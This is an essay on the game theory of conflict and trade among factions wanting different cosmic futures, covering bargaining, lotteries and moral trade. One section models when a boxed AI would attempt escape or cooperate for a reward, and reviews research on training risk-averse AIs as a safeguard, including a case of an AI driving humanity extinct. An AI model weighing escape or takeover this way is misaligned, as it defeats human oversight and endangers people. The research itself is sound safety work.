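# Conflict and cooperation among agents who want different large-scale futures

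## The question, and why abundance does not settle it

Suppose several powerful agents disagree about what the whole reachable universe should become. One may want to fill it with as many happy lives as it can hold, while another may want to leave it as untouched wilderness. The agents could be states, political or religious movements, single people or artificial minds. A faction here means an agent, or a group acting as one, with its own ranking of possible futures. Whether factions share, trade, race, threaten or fight is a question for decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain, and for game theory, which studies what happens when each agent's result also depends on the others' choices.

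The literature is small and fairly recent. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who spread between the stars without enforceable property rights, so that the fastest travellers end up holding the frontier. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, and Salamon, in a talk on their joint work, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, asked when a powerful AI would cooperate for a reward and when it would gamble on seizing everything. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, extended the question to any factions with different values that compete for power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, asked whether trade between such factions could bring about a future close to the best possible.

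### An even fight

Tomasik imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. Deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the pain in them. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. The winner can impose its values on everything within reach. The movements are equally strong, so each has a 50% chance of winning.

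To compare the race with a deal, we need utilities, which are numbers for how much each side likes each outcome. Losing counts as 0 for either side and winning as 100. An outcome is worth 60 to a faction if the faction likes it exactly as much as a 60% chance of total victory with a 40% chance of total defeat. Expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so the race is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 to each side. The two scales have no common unit, so adding an ecologist's 60 to a welfarist's 60 would be meaningless. But we can ask whether each side does better with the deal on its own scale.

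Under the deal, the welfarists get rid of about 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They keep some of every species and add robot animals, or simulated ones that do not suffer, for ecologists who mainly want the spectacle. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this package about 60% as good as complete victory, and he gives the welfarists 60% as well. Each side then gets 60% for certain instead of an expected 50%.

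The figure of 60 is illustrative, and the conclusion depends on it. Tomasik mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to know that there were predators in his woods and would have been less happy with robots in their place. If most ecologists shared that preference strongly enough to value the package at 45, they would rather race than accept it.

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each faction expects to get if they make no deal, here 50 and 50. These figures depend only on the odds of winning, not on what would be just. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one faction better off and none worse off, such as moving from the race to the deal at 60 and 60. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every faction prefers to fighting.

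One can also plot every outcome the two sides could reach together, with the welfarists' utility *A* on one axis and the ecologists' utility *D* on the other. The outer edge of that region is the Pareto frontier, where neither side can gain any more except at the other's expense. For illustration Tomasik uses the curve *D* = 100 − *A*²/100. A few points, worked out from that formula, show what it implies at even odds:

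| Outcome | Animal welfarists (*A*) | Deep ecologists (*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| Race at even odds | 50 | 50 |
| The rough compromise | 60 | 60 |
| Point on the curve where both get the same number | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| End of the range that suits the ecologists best | 50 | 75 |
| End of the range that suits the welfarists best | 70.7 | 50 |

The rough compromise lies slightly inside the curve, since the ecologists could have 100 − 3600/100 = 64 with the welfarists still at 60. Both factions prefer any point on the curve between the last two rows to a race. That range is wide, so even after agreeing not to fight, they can still disagree about which point to choose.

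The curve bulges outward because each side can start by giving up things that matter little to it and a lot to the other. But the curve is the straight line *A* + *D* = 100 if one faction wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, no object can be both, and each faction values a sure half of the universe exactly as much as a 50% chance of the whole. The race is already on that line, so, as Tomasik concedes in a footnote, such factions neither gain nor lose by a split.

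His example also makes fighting look better than it is, because the race uses up no resources, the winner gets the prize undamaged, and both sides know the odds. The losses from a real struggle would push the disagreement point below 50 and 50, which should make a deal even more attractive. Yet two evenly matched bull seals, which could split a harem of a hundred cows equally and avoid injury, as Tomasik points out, often fight instead.

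### How much there is to divide

A natural reply is that a rich enough future makes the quarrel pointless, because a civilisation with billions of galaxies would surely have room for both the ecologists and the welfarists, with most of the galaxies left over.

The part of the universe that anyone can reach is finite, however. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These are less than 5% of the galaxies that we can currently observe. *A Map of the Universe* (2003) calculated that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which falls within Ord's range.

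These are upper limits, and reachable resources, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting here could ever get to and use, may be far smaller. Ships that average a tenth of the speed of light would cover a tenth of the distance and so a thousandth of the volume, or roughly 20 million galaxies. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be impossible.

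The number of reachable galaxies is also shrinking, though slowly. About three slip out of reach every year, or one in five billion, and Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the total. This loss gives factions little reason to hurry, so if they do rush outward, it will be mostly because of each other.

Better technology could increase the energy obtained from each galaxy. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter spiraling into a black hole can radiate 5.7%, more than fifty times as much. But this gain would multiply every faction's share by the same factor, so the factions would still have to decide how to divide a limited supply.

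The cosmology is less certain. Ord's figures assume the standard model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. A modest departure from that would still leave a finite number of reachable galaxies. If the acceleration turned out to be a measurement error, or if it stopped, the limits would need to be recalculated. There is also a remote possibility of extracting usable energy from dark energy, the total of which grows without bound as space expands. On the best current account, though, the total of reachable resources is enormous but fixed.

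### Whose wants abundance can meet

Whether an enormous amount of resources is enough depends on what an agent wants. Divided among the about 8 billion people alive, 20 billion galaxies come to two and a half each. For some agents, that is far more than they could ever want. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who would like one immortal copy of herself, or perhaps five or ten for safety, but has little use for a universe full of them. People who only want the human race to survive are nearly as easy to satisfy. Such preferences are satiable, meaning that a small, fixed amount of resources satisfies them almost fully.

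Salamon's talk makes the point precise with a toy agent whose utility is the number of copies of a particular genome, up to a ceiling of *n* copies. Let *R* be the number of copies that all reachable resources could support, and *s* the share of those resources that the agent controls. The agent reaches its maximum utility once *sR* reaches *n*, so it needs a share of *n*/*R*. As the universe gets richer, *R* grows and the share the agent needs approaches zero. "Post-scarcity", the popular name for a future in which everyone has plenty, accurately describes this agent's situation.

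An agent with constant, or linear, returns to resources has no ceiling on the value it can gain, because each further unit adds as much value as the last. If controlling everything is worth *R* to the agent, controlling a share *s* is worth *sR*, which is the same fraction of total victory whatever the size of *R*. A universe a thousand times richer makes an agent that controls half of it a thousand times better off, but also makes the other half a thousand times more worth taking. Abundance therefore does not reduce the agent's conflict with a rival of the same kind.

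Such wants can be altruistic, like a utilitarian's desire for as many happy lives as possible, or purely selfish. Forethought's selfish examples include someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, someone who collects galaxies as other people collect coins, and someone who wants ever more shrines to himself.

Other agents care what happens in territory that is not theirs. The ecologists and the welfarists are both like this, so giving each a planet would not end their dispute. If the ecologists filled a million worlds in a remote galaxy with faithful copies of Earth's ecosystems, the welfarists would see a catastrophe a million times the size of the present one. The distance would not matter to them, because their preferences are about the whole universe. Abundance can make matters worse for such factions, since a rival with more resources can put more of them to the wrong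 use. Rivalry over rank is equally hard to resolve through abundance. In another of Forethought's examples, people want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rivals have, and two such people cannot both get what they want, however large the universe is.

Most people have some wants that are quickly satisfied and others that are not, which complicates the hopeful view of abundance. While resources are short, people spend them on food, safety and comfort. As they get richer, each further unit of comfort adds less, and they spend more on whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this as a good argument that such wants will absorb most cosmic resources, if anyone decides deliberately how to use them. Great wealth could therefore lead people to act mainly on the preferences that wealth cannot satisfy.

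There is little evidence that the desires that fade slowly as people get richer will be altruistic, as some people hope. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought rightly treats this as weak evidence, since a few billion dollars is tiny compared with the resources of a galaxy, and people might behave differently if they had more. But there is no sign in these figures that the very rich run out of things to want for themselves.

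The same mixture makes the timing of a bargain important. Someone who wants comfort first, but would also like a few thousand galaxies, might settle today for comfort and feel that she had most of what she wanted. If the bargaining starts after everyone has become very rich, she already has the comfort and only the galaxies are left to discuss. Forethought points out that she is then no longer easy to satisfy.

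## When a guaranteed share beats a chance of everything

Someone who wants a few thousand galaxies will hold out for more than someone who wants only comfort. We can measure the difference by asking each of them for the smallest guaranteed share they would accept in place of a given chance of winning everything. Decision theorists call that share the certainty equivalent of the gamble.

Suppose a faction has a chance *p* of winning a fight for all the reachable resources, and gets nothing if it loses. Let *u*(*s*) be the value it puts on a share *s*, with *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. The fight is then worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. The certain equivalent *c* is the guaranteed share that the faction values as much as the fight, so *u*(*c*) = *p*.

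Whether a split can beat a fight depends on the sum of the factions' certain equivalents, each measured as a fraction of the whole. If the sum is below 1, some split gives every faction more than its certain equivalent, so all of them are better off than if they fought. If it is exactly 1, the only split that no faction rejects gives each one exactly its certain equivalent, and nobody gains. If it is above 1, every split leaves at least one faction with less than its certain equivalent, and that faction would rather fight.

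Two equal rivals each have a probability *p* = 0.5 of winning everything. If returns diminish, so that a share *s* is worth √*s* to them, each will accept a quarter, because √0.25 = 0.5. Those minimum shares total 0.5, and the remaining half can be used to give both rivals more than their minimum. With linear returns, each needs at least 0.5, and the total is exactly 1. If a share is worth *s*², each needs about 0.71, because 0.71² is about 0.5. The total is then about 1.41, so no split will satisfy both.

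A faction with increasing returns may still accept a split if its rival is easy to satisfy, because both can gain whenever the shares they need add up to less than the whole. For example, one faction's utility might be the square root of its share and the other's the square of its share, with each having an even chance of winning everything in a fight. To do as well as by fighting, the first needs 0.25 of the universe and the second needs about 0.71, for a total of 0.96. If they split the universe 27 to 73, both do slightly better than by fighting.

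Unequal power changes the share each faction needs, but not whether a split can satisfy them all. Linear factions with chances of 80% and 20% need shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which again add up to 1. Square-root factions with the same chances need only 0.64 and 0.04. The contrast grows with the number of factions. Ten equal square-root factions need a tenth of the universe in total, while ten equal quadratic factions would need more than three times the whole universe.

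All this assumes that the factions agree about the odds and that each cares only about the size of its own share, which is not true of the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists.

### Tossing a coin for the universe

Tomasik gives an example of an agent with increasing returns. It believes that a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size, so it would like to build a single brain out of all the matter within reach. If the amount of matter is *M*, an even chance of getting all of it is worth *M*²/2 on average, while a guaranteed half is worth only (*M*/2)² = *M*²/4. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (Yass, 2024) calls such agents convex, because the curve of value against resources bends upwards, and calls agents with diminishing returns concave.

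Tomasik thinks that convex agents are rare. They would also tend to become rarer by gambling with each other. If 1,024 of them with equal holdings paired off and bet everything, and the winners kept doing the same, after ten rounds one agent would own all the holdings and the other 1,023 would have nothing. Anyone who only counted agents would therefore underestimate how much power such preferences might have.

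An agent's circumstances can have a similar effect. Suppose two fleets must leave a dying star, and each needs at least 60% of the available fuel to get anywhere. No split of the fuel is enough for both, whatever their crews value. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) formally models agents that may have to stop acting when their resources run out, and finds that this pressure can make them either more cautious or more reckless.

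Factions that reject every split do not have to fight, however. They can agree to toss a coin for the whole prize. Suppose that a war at even odds would destroy a tenth of everything. For two equal rivals, the options are then worth the following to each side (worked out from the formulas above):

| Value of a share *s* | Even split | Coin toss for everything | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*s* (diminishing returns) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
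| *s* (linear returns) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| *s*² (increasing returns) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The quadratic rivals prefer war to an even split, but they prefer the coin toss to war, so they still have a good reason to cooperate. If one side is stronger, the lottery can reflect that by giving a faction that would win a war four times out of five an 80% chance in the draw, without the destruction of a war.

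Lotteries also help when the prize cannot be divided. Two factions might both want sole control of the original Earth and refuse to accept a copy, or both want the right to write a constitution that binds everyone. A 50% chance of getting such a prize is worth half as much to a faction as the prize, even if half of the prize may be worth nothing. This is true whether or not the faction is risk-averse about ordinary resources.

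The loser of a lottery for everything is left with nothing, and if it still has its weapons, an even chance in a war looks better than honouring the result. A lottery therefore needs some way to stop the loser from going back on it, such as having both sides hand over their weapons before the draw. This is less of a problem with a split, because each side has a share it could lose by fighting.

### An AI deciding whether to escape

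Salamon's talk applies the same reasoning to a single AI that its makers still keep in a box. The AI estimates that if it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of winning the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperates instead, it receives a reward. It will try to escape only if trying has a higher expected utility than cooperating.

For an AI with linear returns, the reward would have to exceed 80% of the universe. Square-root returns would lower that threshold only to 64%, since 0.8² = 0.64. Only an AI whose returns diminish much faster would accept a share small enough to offer.

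An agent that wants up to *n* copies of a genome may settle for a small guaranteed share of the universe, depending on the size of *n*. If a trillionth of the universe is enough for *n* copies, the agent prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything, because the rest of the universe would add nothing it values. If *n* is as many copies as the universe can hold, the agent prefers the 10% chance, which is worth a hundred billion times as much to it as the guaranteed trillionth.

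Salamon argues that an agent with an even higher ceiling may become cautious again. Suppose it would like 10²⁰⁰ copies, far more than all known matter could supply. Suppose it also assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to some strange physics, perhaps involving wormholes, that would give it the resources for all of them. This possibility is worth 10⁻²⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ = 10¹⁸⁰ copies in expectation, vastly more than the agent could make by ordinary means, so it puts all its resources into physics experiments. A second galaxy full of laboratories presumably adds less to the chance of a breakthrough than the first one did. The agent therefore has diminishing returns to resources, so a guaranteed share appeals to it.

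I would not put much weight on this, as it were, second conversion.

Experiments might have increasing returns, for example if the decisive experiment needed an accelerator too large to build with any single share. The argument also applies only to an agent that bases all its decisions on a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

Salamon cites Posner as evidence that strong caution is common. Posner described asking people to choose between a guaranteed happy life in the United States and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years. Most apparently chose the ordinary life. Salamon would take the 10% chance, but she expects that nearly everyone would choose the ordinary life if the odds were 1 in 10²⁰. An imagined choice about one's own life is weak evidence about how a faction would treat galaxies, but it does suggest that linear returns are far from universal.

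One of the two limits Salamon names for such deals is that people may not keep their promises. They might shut the AI down as soon as they learn about the loophole it could have used, or their society might be too unstable to follow through. Small promises that people can keep quickly are easier to believe.

The second limit is relative power. Let *q* be the probability that the AI will receive its reward *x* if it cooperates, and *p* the probability that its escape would succeed. Cooperation is better for the AI if *q* × *u*(*x*) > *p*, or *u*(*x*) > *p*/*q*. Since *u*(*x*) is at most 1, this requires *p* to be smaller than *q*. An AI that thinks its escape is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promise will therefore reject every offer, however modest its wants. People have no need to bargain with an AI much weaker than they are. Deals are useful between these extremes,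 where, as Shulman pointed out, a lower chance of success also gives the AI less reason to try to escape.

### Whether growth weakens the motive to grab

The engineer Eric Drexler makes a more general case for optimism in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He considers two actors who expect advanced AI to multiply the world's resources a thousandfold. That would take about 200 years at the economy's usual growth rate of about 3.5% a year, but Drexler has in mind an expansion that decision-makers can foresee and plan for. He argues that each actor would then care much more about getting a substantial share of the new wealth than about raising that share from 50% to 90%.

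His model uses logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of one's holdings is worth the same. Suppose that each actor holds half of today's resources and can either accept half of the expanded total or try to grab 90% of it. Suppose too that a failed grab leaves an actor with only what it has today. The table gives the chance of success at which grabbing becomes as good as sharing (worked out here from those assumptions):

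| Growth in total resources | Logarithmic returns | Linear returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000-fold | 92% | 56% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 96% | 56% |

With logarithmic returns, growth keeps raising the probability of success the actor needs before a grab makes sense. With linear returns, growth raises the required probability at first, because both actors have some new wealth to lose, but never above 56%. Drexler's conclusion therefore depends on diminishing returns.

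The case for a guaranteed share also depends on when the actors decide. Under logarithmic utility, going from 50% to 90% of the total is worth as much after the expansion as before it. That step looks small only next to the enormous gain both actors are about to make. Drexler acknowledges this in a footnote, where he stresses that they must face a single decision about the whole transformation, viewed from their position today. Once they are a thousand times richer and used to it, they disagree over 50% or 90% as sharply as before.

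Drexler lists further reasons for hope, such as wants that are easy to satisfy and information that many people can use at once. But he admits that a desire for power over others remains a problem.

### What the very rich would spend their wealth on

Returns to wealth may not keep diminishing, because the rich tend to spend on whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* illustrates this with a budget in which each person gets a value of √*x* from spending *x* dollars on basics such as food and shelter, and 0.025 from every dollar spent on simulations of himself. An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which is more than 0.025 until *x* reaches 400. Someone with $400 therefore buys only basics. Someone with $10,000 spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations, and a dictator with $100 trillion also spends only $400 on basics.

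Under the same formula, the gains from splitting a prize shrink as the prize grows. This person would accept a guaranteed $100, or 25% of the prize, in place of an even chance of $400 or nothing. He would need $4,800, or 48%, to give up an even chance of $10,000, and $499,800, or almost exactly half, to give up an even chance of $1 million. The guaranteed shares that two such rivals would accept therefore add up to 50% of the prize at $400 and just under 100% at $1 million. Growth leaves almost no gain from a split, which is the opposite of what Drexler's model predicts.

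Forethought also argues that people with diminishing returns will avoid risky strategies with high rewards, such as giving up secure resources near Earth for a larger claim on distant ones that someone else may already occupy. It expects them to trade away most of their resources to people with linear preferences. If so, selection could leave people with linear preferences in control of most of the universe, even if they are few at the start and no one uses force.

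There are also philosophical reasons to value resources linearly. One might think that the value of helping people today should not depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies or lived in the distant past. Given some standard technical assumptions, only theories that value population linearly, at a given level of wellbeing, meet that condition.

A second reason applies even to someone who thinks additional happiness matters less the more of it there already is. If she can change the total only slightly, she will act much as a linear agent would, because any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose the value of the universe is the square root of the happiness in it, 10,000 units exist whatever she does, and she could add up to 100 more. She would value an even chance of adding all 100 as much as a guaranteed gain of about 49.9 units (again worked out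 here), while a linear agent would value it as much as a guaranteed 50.

People's current behavior is evidence against all this. When they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought, they rarely give a much larger share of their income. Forethought suggests that many people may devote a fixed fraction of their resources to each kind of goal. One can model such a person as two inner parties, one selfish and one altruistic, that each have logarithmic returns and bargain over the budget. The split they reach is the same at every level of wealth. But if the altruistic party has linear returns instead, its share of the budget grows as the person gets richer.

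Forethought says it is very uncertain which pattern will prevail, and the evidence doesn't justify more confidence. How donors respond to a better charity is weak evidence of what they would do with a billion times their present income. The selection argument is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that some people have linear preferences and that the others are willing to sell. Even if it is right, factions with linear preferences can still split the universe to avoid the losses of a war.

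### Building agents that settle for little

Unlike a person, an artificial agent has makers who may be able to choose how its returns diminish. Research on this has grown quickly, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) cites ten works from 2024 to 2026 on making deals with AI systems. In the main proposal, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill want developers to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources. This would be a safeguard in case the AIs turn out to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

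The proposal uses the formula *u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*), where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent values a given gamble the same whether it is rich or poor. Dhoot and colleagues calculate that with α = 0.01, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about as much to the AI as a guaranteed $38. Because *u*(*w*) never exceeds 1, gaining even the whole universe adds very little once the AI has a few hundred dollars.

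Suppose that such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and people have a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay. The condition derived above requires *u*(*x*) > 50/51, so *x* must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Thornley and MacAskill calculate an offer of $394, equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. A linear AI with the same beliefs would want more than 98% of the universe. Even if α is 10,000 times smaller, so that the AI is nearly indifferent to risk when only $1,000 is at stake, about $3.94 million is enough.

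A rival could not easily outbid such an offer. If the AI thinks the rival has only a 50% chance of keeping its promise, it prefers the $394 to the rival's offer of the whole universe. But too much risk aversion is also harmful, since an AI with a much higher α would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than work for a 51% chance of $394.

An AI might come to find these preferences absurd and abandon them. Forethought replies that they are at least consistent, so nobody can lead the AI through a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off. If the AI rejects a gamble once, it also rejects any number of independent repetitions of it. A more worrying problem is that the formula makes an AI extremely averse to very bad outcomes. An AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of an even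 worse fate. The proposal therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

Developers who want to train such preferences into an AI can safely do so only on small gambles, so they need its caution to carry over to a gamble for everything. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and then tested it on hypothetical choices with astronomically high stakes. The model chose the safe, cooperative option 2% of the time before this training and about 70% of the time after the most successful kinds of it. A failure rate of about 30% is still far too high when a single gamble could decide everything, and Zhang and colleagues say the method is not yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe.

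Dhoot and colleagues instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as though that description were always in front of them, without showing them the format of the test. When the researchers changed how they presented the choices, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average. Models trained directly on the original test did so between 46% and 57% of the time. With the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious in every close case. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which nobody had trained them to do.

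## What factions with different values can gain from trade

When two equal factions with linear returns want the same resources for themselves, all they gain by splitting the universe is avoiding a war. If they want different things, each can trade what it values less for what it values more, and both can end up with more than half of what total victory would have brought them.

### A deal between people who disagree

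*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives a hypothetical example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because farmed animals suffer. Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that help people in poor countries, but he thinks animals do not matter morally and eats meat because it is convenient. Without changing their minds about animals or poverty, they agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Victoria used to give about $100 a year and would not have given 1% just to help the poor, but the deal roughly doubles what she does for animals. Paul gives up a little convenience, and several hundred dollars more a year goes to the poor.

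Ord calls this moral trade and defines it as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat would also count. Two charities swapping a car for a new website would not be making a moral trade, because they could make the same exchange if they agreed about everything.

Direct opponents can also trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they send all $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. This can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Giving $1,000 to each campaign is then worth as much to Rebecca as giving $500 to hers alone. She should accept the deal if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter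 as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

Groups with different values have already made such trades, some of them large. Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, describes how the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in 1987, in return for protected areas in the Amazon. Governments and charities have since made more than 140 similar swaps. Before the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states swap votes with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones. Both sides could gain because a vote for Gore was more useful in a close state, while a vote for Nader counted equally anywhere towards the 5% he needed for federal funding.

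Trust is harder to establish in such deals than in ordinary purchases. Victoria cannot watch every meal Paul eats. They could each leave money with a third party and agree that whoever breaks the deal loses it, but Victoria also has to believe that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and he thinks that contract law cannot provide it. Someone who cares nothing for animals might even start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable and bargaining very easy. That would prevent broken promises, but people could still misrepresent what they would have done without a deal.

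### Whether people would accept

Pelc put a deal like Rebecca and Christopher's to 4,383 Americans in two survey experiments in 2024. In the first, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and that a stranger called Taylor was about to give $100 to the opposite one. For half of them, the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, and for the other half, the two sides of the abortion debate. They could instead agree to send both donations to a charity they had picked earlier, such as a children's hospital or an animal shelter. The deal appealed to 86.2% of those asked about the parties and 73% of those asked about abortion.

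The second experiment made the offer less attractive. Pelc ran it in the last days of the presidential campaign, recruited only self-described Democrats and Republicans, and replaced the charity with the conservation of public parks. Just over 83% of the 2,139 participants still accepted, including 78% of the strong partisans and 88% of the moderates.

Pelc also asked everyone in the first experiment for the main reason they might hesitate (percentages worked out from the published counts):

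| Main reason to hesitate | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals about political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Distrust of Taylor was the most common specific worry, and Pelc's model helps explain it. Suppose a Democrat gains γ from each dollar that goes to her party, loses γ from each dollar that goes to the Republicans, and gains α from each dollar that goes to the charity. If both sides give $100 to their parties, she gets 100γ − 100γ = 0. If both keep the deal and give to the charity instead, she gets 200α, which is better however partisan she is. But if she cheats while the other side keeps its word, she gets 100γ + 100α, which is better still if γ is larger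 than α. Strong partisans therefore have more to gain by cheating and lose more if the other side cheats.

Participants were about equally likely to accept whether they were told their opponent was strongly committed or moderate (83% versus 82%). Pelc suggests that two effects cancelled out, because people gain more by restraining a committed opponent but also like dealing with such an opponent less. A simpler explanation is that $100 does the other party the same amount of good whoever gives it.

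Half the participants in the first experiment read beforehand that members of Congress routinely trade votes. This made them less willing to accept the deal, though Pelc had expected it to make the deal seem more normal. The effect did not appear among participants who judged actions mainly by their consequences.

The money in both experiments was imaginary, so accepting cost nothing and nobody had a chance to cheat. The results suggest that most people don't strongly object to such deals on principle. They are much weaker evidence that people would keep the deals they made, or that factions would behave the same way with galaxies at stake.

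### What is left to trade when technology is complete

Some of today's reasons for trade may disappear. Investors often trade because they disagree about what a company will be worth, and Forethought expects such disagreements to become rarer once everyone has superintelligent advice. But people could still want different things after discovering every useful technology.

Factions might want different materials. One may need rocky planets at the right distance from a star, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. They might also care about different places. One may be attached to our solar system, while the other would be just as happy in a remote galaxy.

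A faction that wants to help people alive today will want resources sooner than one that does not mind when it gets them. Suppose the impatient faction values a star received in a thousand years at a tenth of a star today. If it promises the patient faction three stars in a thousand years in return for one now, it gives up the equivalent of 0.3 stars today and gets one, while the patient faction ends up with three stars instead of one.

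Cautious factions could also trade risky claims on distant galaxies for secure resources. Some of these risks may never go away, since even a very advanced civilisation might be unable to find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Factions might also save resources by sharing large projects, for example if one huge computer did more work per unit of energy than several smaller ones.

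An example shows how much even factions with linear returns can gain from such differences. Suppose that the universe contains only planets and black holes, and that controlling all of it is worth 100 to each of two factions. The first faction values the planets at 80 and the black holes at 20, and the second values them the other way around. Each faction gets 50 if they split both evenly, but 80 if the first takes all the planets and the second takes all the black holes.

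In Forethought's main example, which is more extreme, most people have common-sense moral views and would regard a flourishing Milky Way as close to the best possible future. A minority are total utilitarians, who want as much total happiness as possible. The first group takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy, giving up only one of the roughly 20 billion within reach.

Utilitarians who began with only 1% of everything could still end up with every galaxy except the Milky Way. They would trade their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of the other galaxies, which the majority has little use for. The terms the majority could get would depend on bargaining. The trade also depends on the majority not minding what the utilitarians do in those galaxies, and many factions would mind.

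In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue more broadly that markets will move resources in space to whoever values them most, even if a few people seize them first. They say an owner who holds out for a better price risks losing everything when others invent a substitute. This argument is reasonable while technology is still advancing, but much weaker once there is nothing left to invent. Trade also does little for a faction that has nothing the owner wants.

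### One use that serves two values

Two factions that want the same materials at the same place and time can still gain from trade if one use of those materials suits both. Forethought calls such a use a hybrid good, and calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, a faction that cares only about bliss and a faction that cares mainly about wisdom could together create a society of minds that are both very blissful and very wise.

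Factions with different values can gain from trade by sharing resources that each would otherwise use separately. Suppose one faction wants blissful minds and the other wants wise ones. Running any mind takes 60 units of energy, and making it blissful takes another 40, as does making it wise. If the factions split 1,400 units evenly and work separately, each gets seven minds of the kind it wants. A mind that is both blissful and wise takes 140 units, so if they work together, they can create ten minds that satisfy both factions. If the two kinds of mind had no energy needs in common, a mind with both qualities would take as much energy as two separate minds, and neither faction would gain.

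Let *h* be the value a faction gets from a unit of resources spent on the hybrid good, divided by the value it would get from spending that unit on its favourite use. Here *h* is 100/140, or 0.71, for both factions. A linear faction that controls half of all resources gains from putting everything into the hybrid good if its *h* is above 0.5. If one side's *h* is below 0.5, both can still gain from some mixture of the hybrid good and that side's favourite, as long as their two values of *h* add up to more than 1.

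The Effective Altruism Forum post *Modeling moral trade in antibiotic resistance* applies similar reasoning to charity. If a project is 60% as cost-effective as one funder requires, that funder should be willing to pay up to 60% of its cost. If the project is also 50% as cost-effective as a second funder requires, the two can fund it together, although neither would fund it alone.

All these gains are limited, because no trade can give a faction more than the whole universe used exactly as it likes. A linear faction with half of the resources already has half of that value, so trade can at most double the value it gets. If *n* such factions each start with 1/*n* of the resources, trade can multiply each one's value by at most *n*. A hybrid good reaches that limit only if it serves each faction as well as that faction's own favourite good would. These limits assume that each faction is indifferent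 to what the others would have done with their shares. A faction that hated those uses could gain more.

A good that has to serve many factions is likely to serve each of them less well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each faction added after the first makes the hybrid good 10% less valuable to everyone:

| Equal factions sharing one good | Value of each unit, compared with their favourite use | Result compared with an even split |
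|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 times as good |
| 5 | 66% | 3.3 times as good |
| 10 | 39% | 3.9 times as good |
| 20 | 14% | 2.7 times as good |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.3 times as good |

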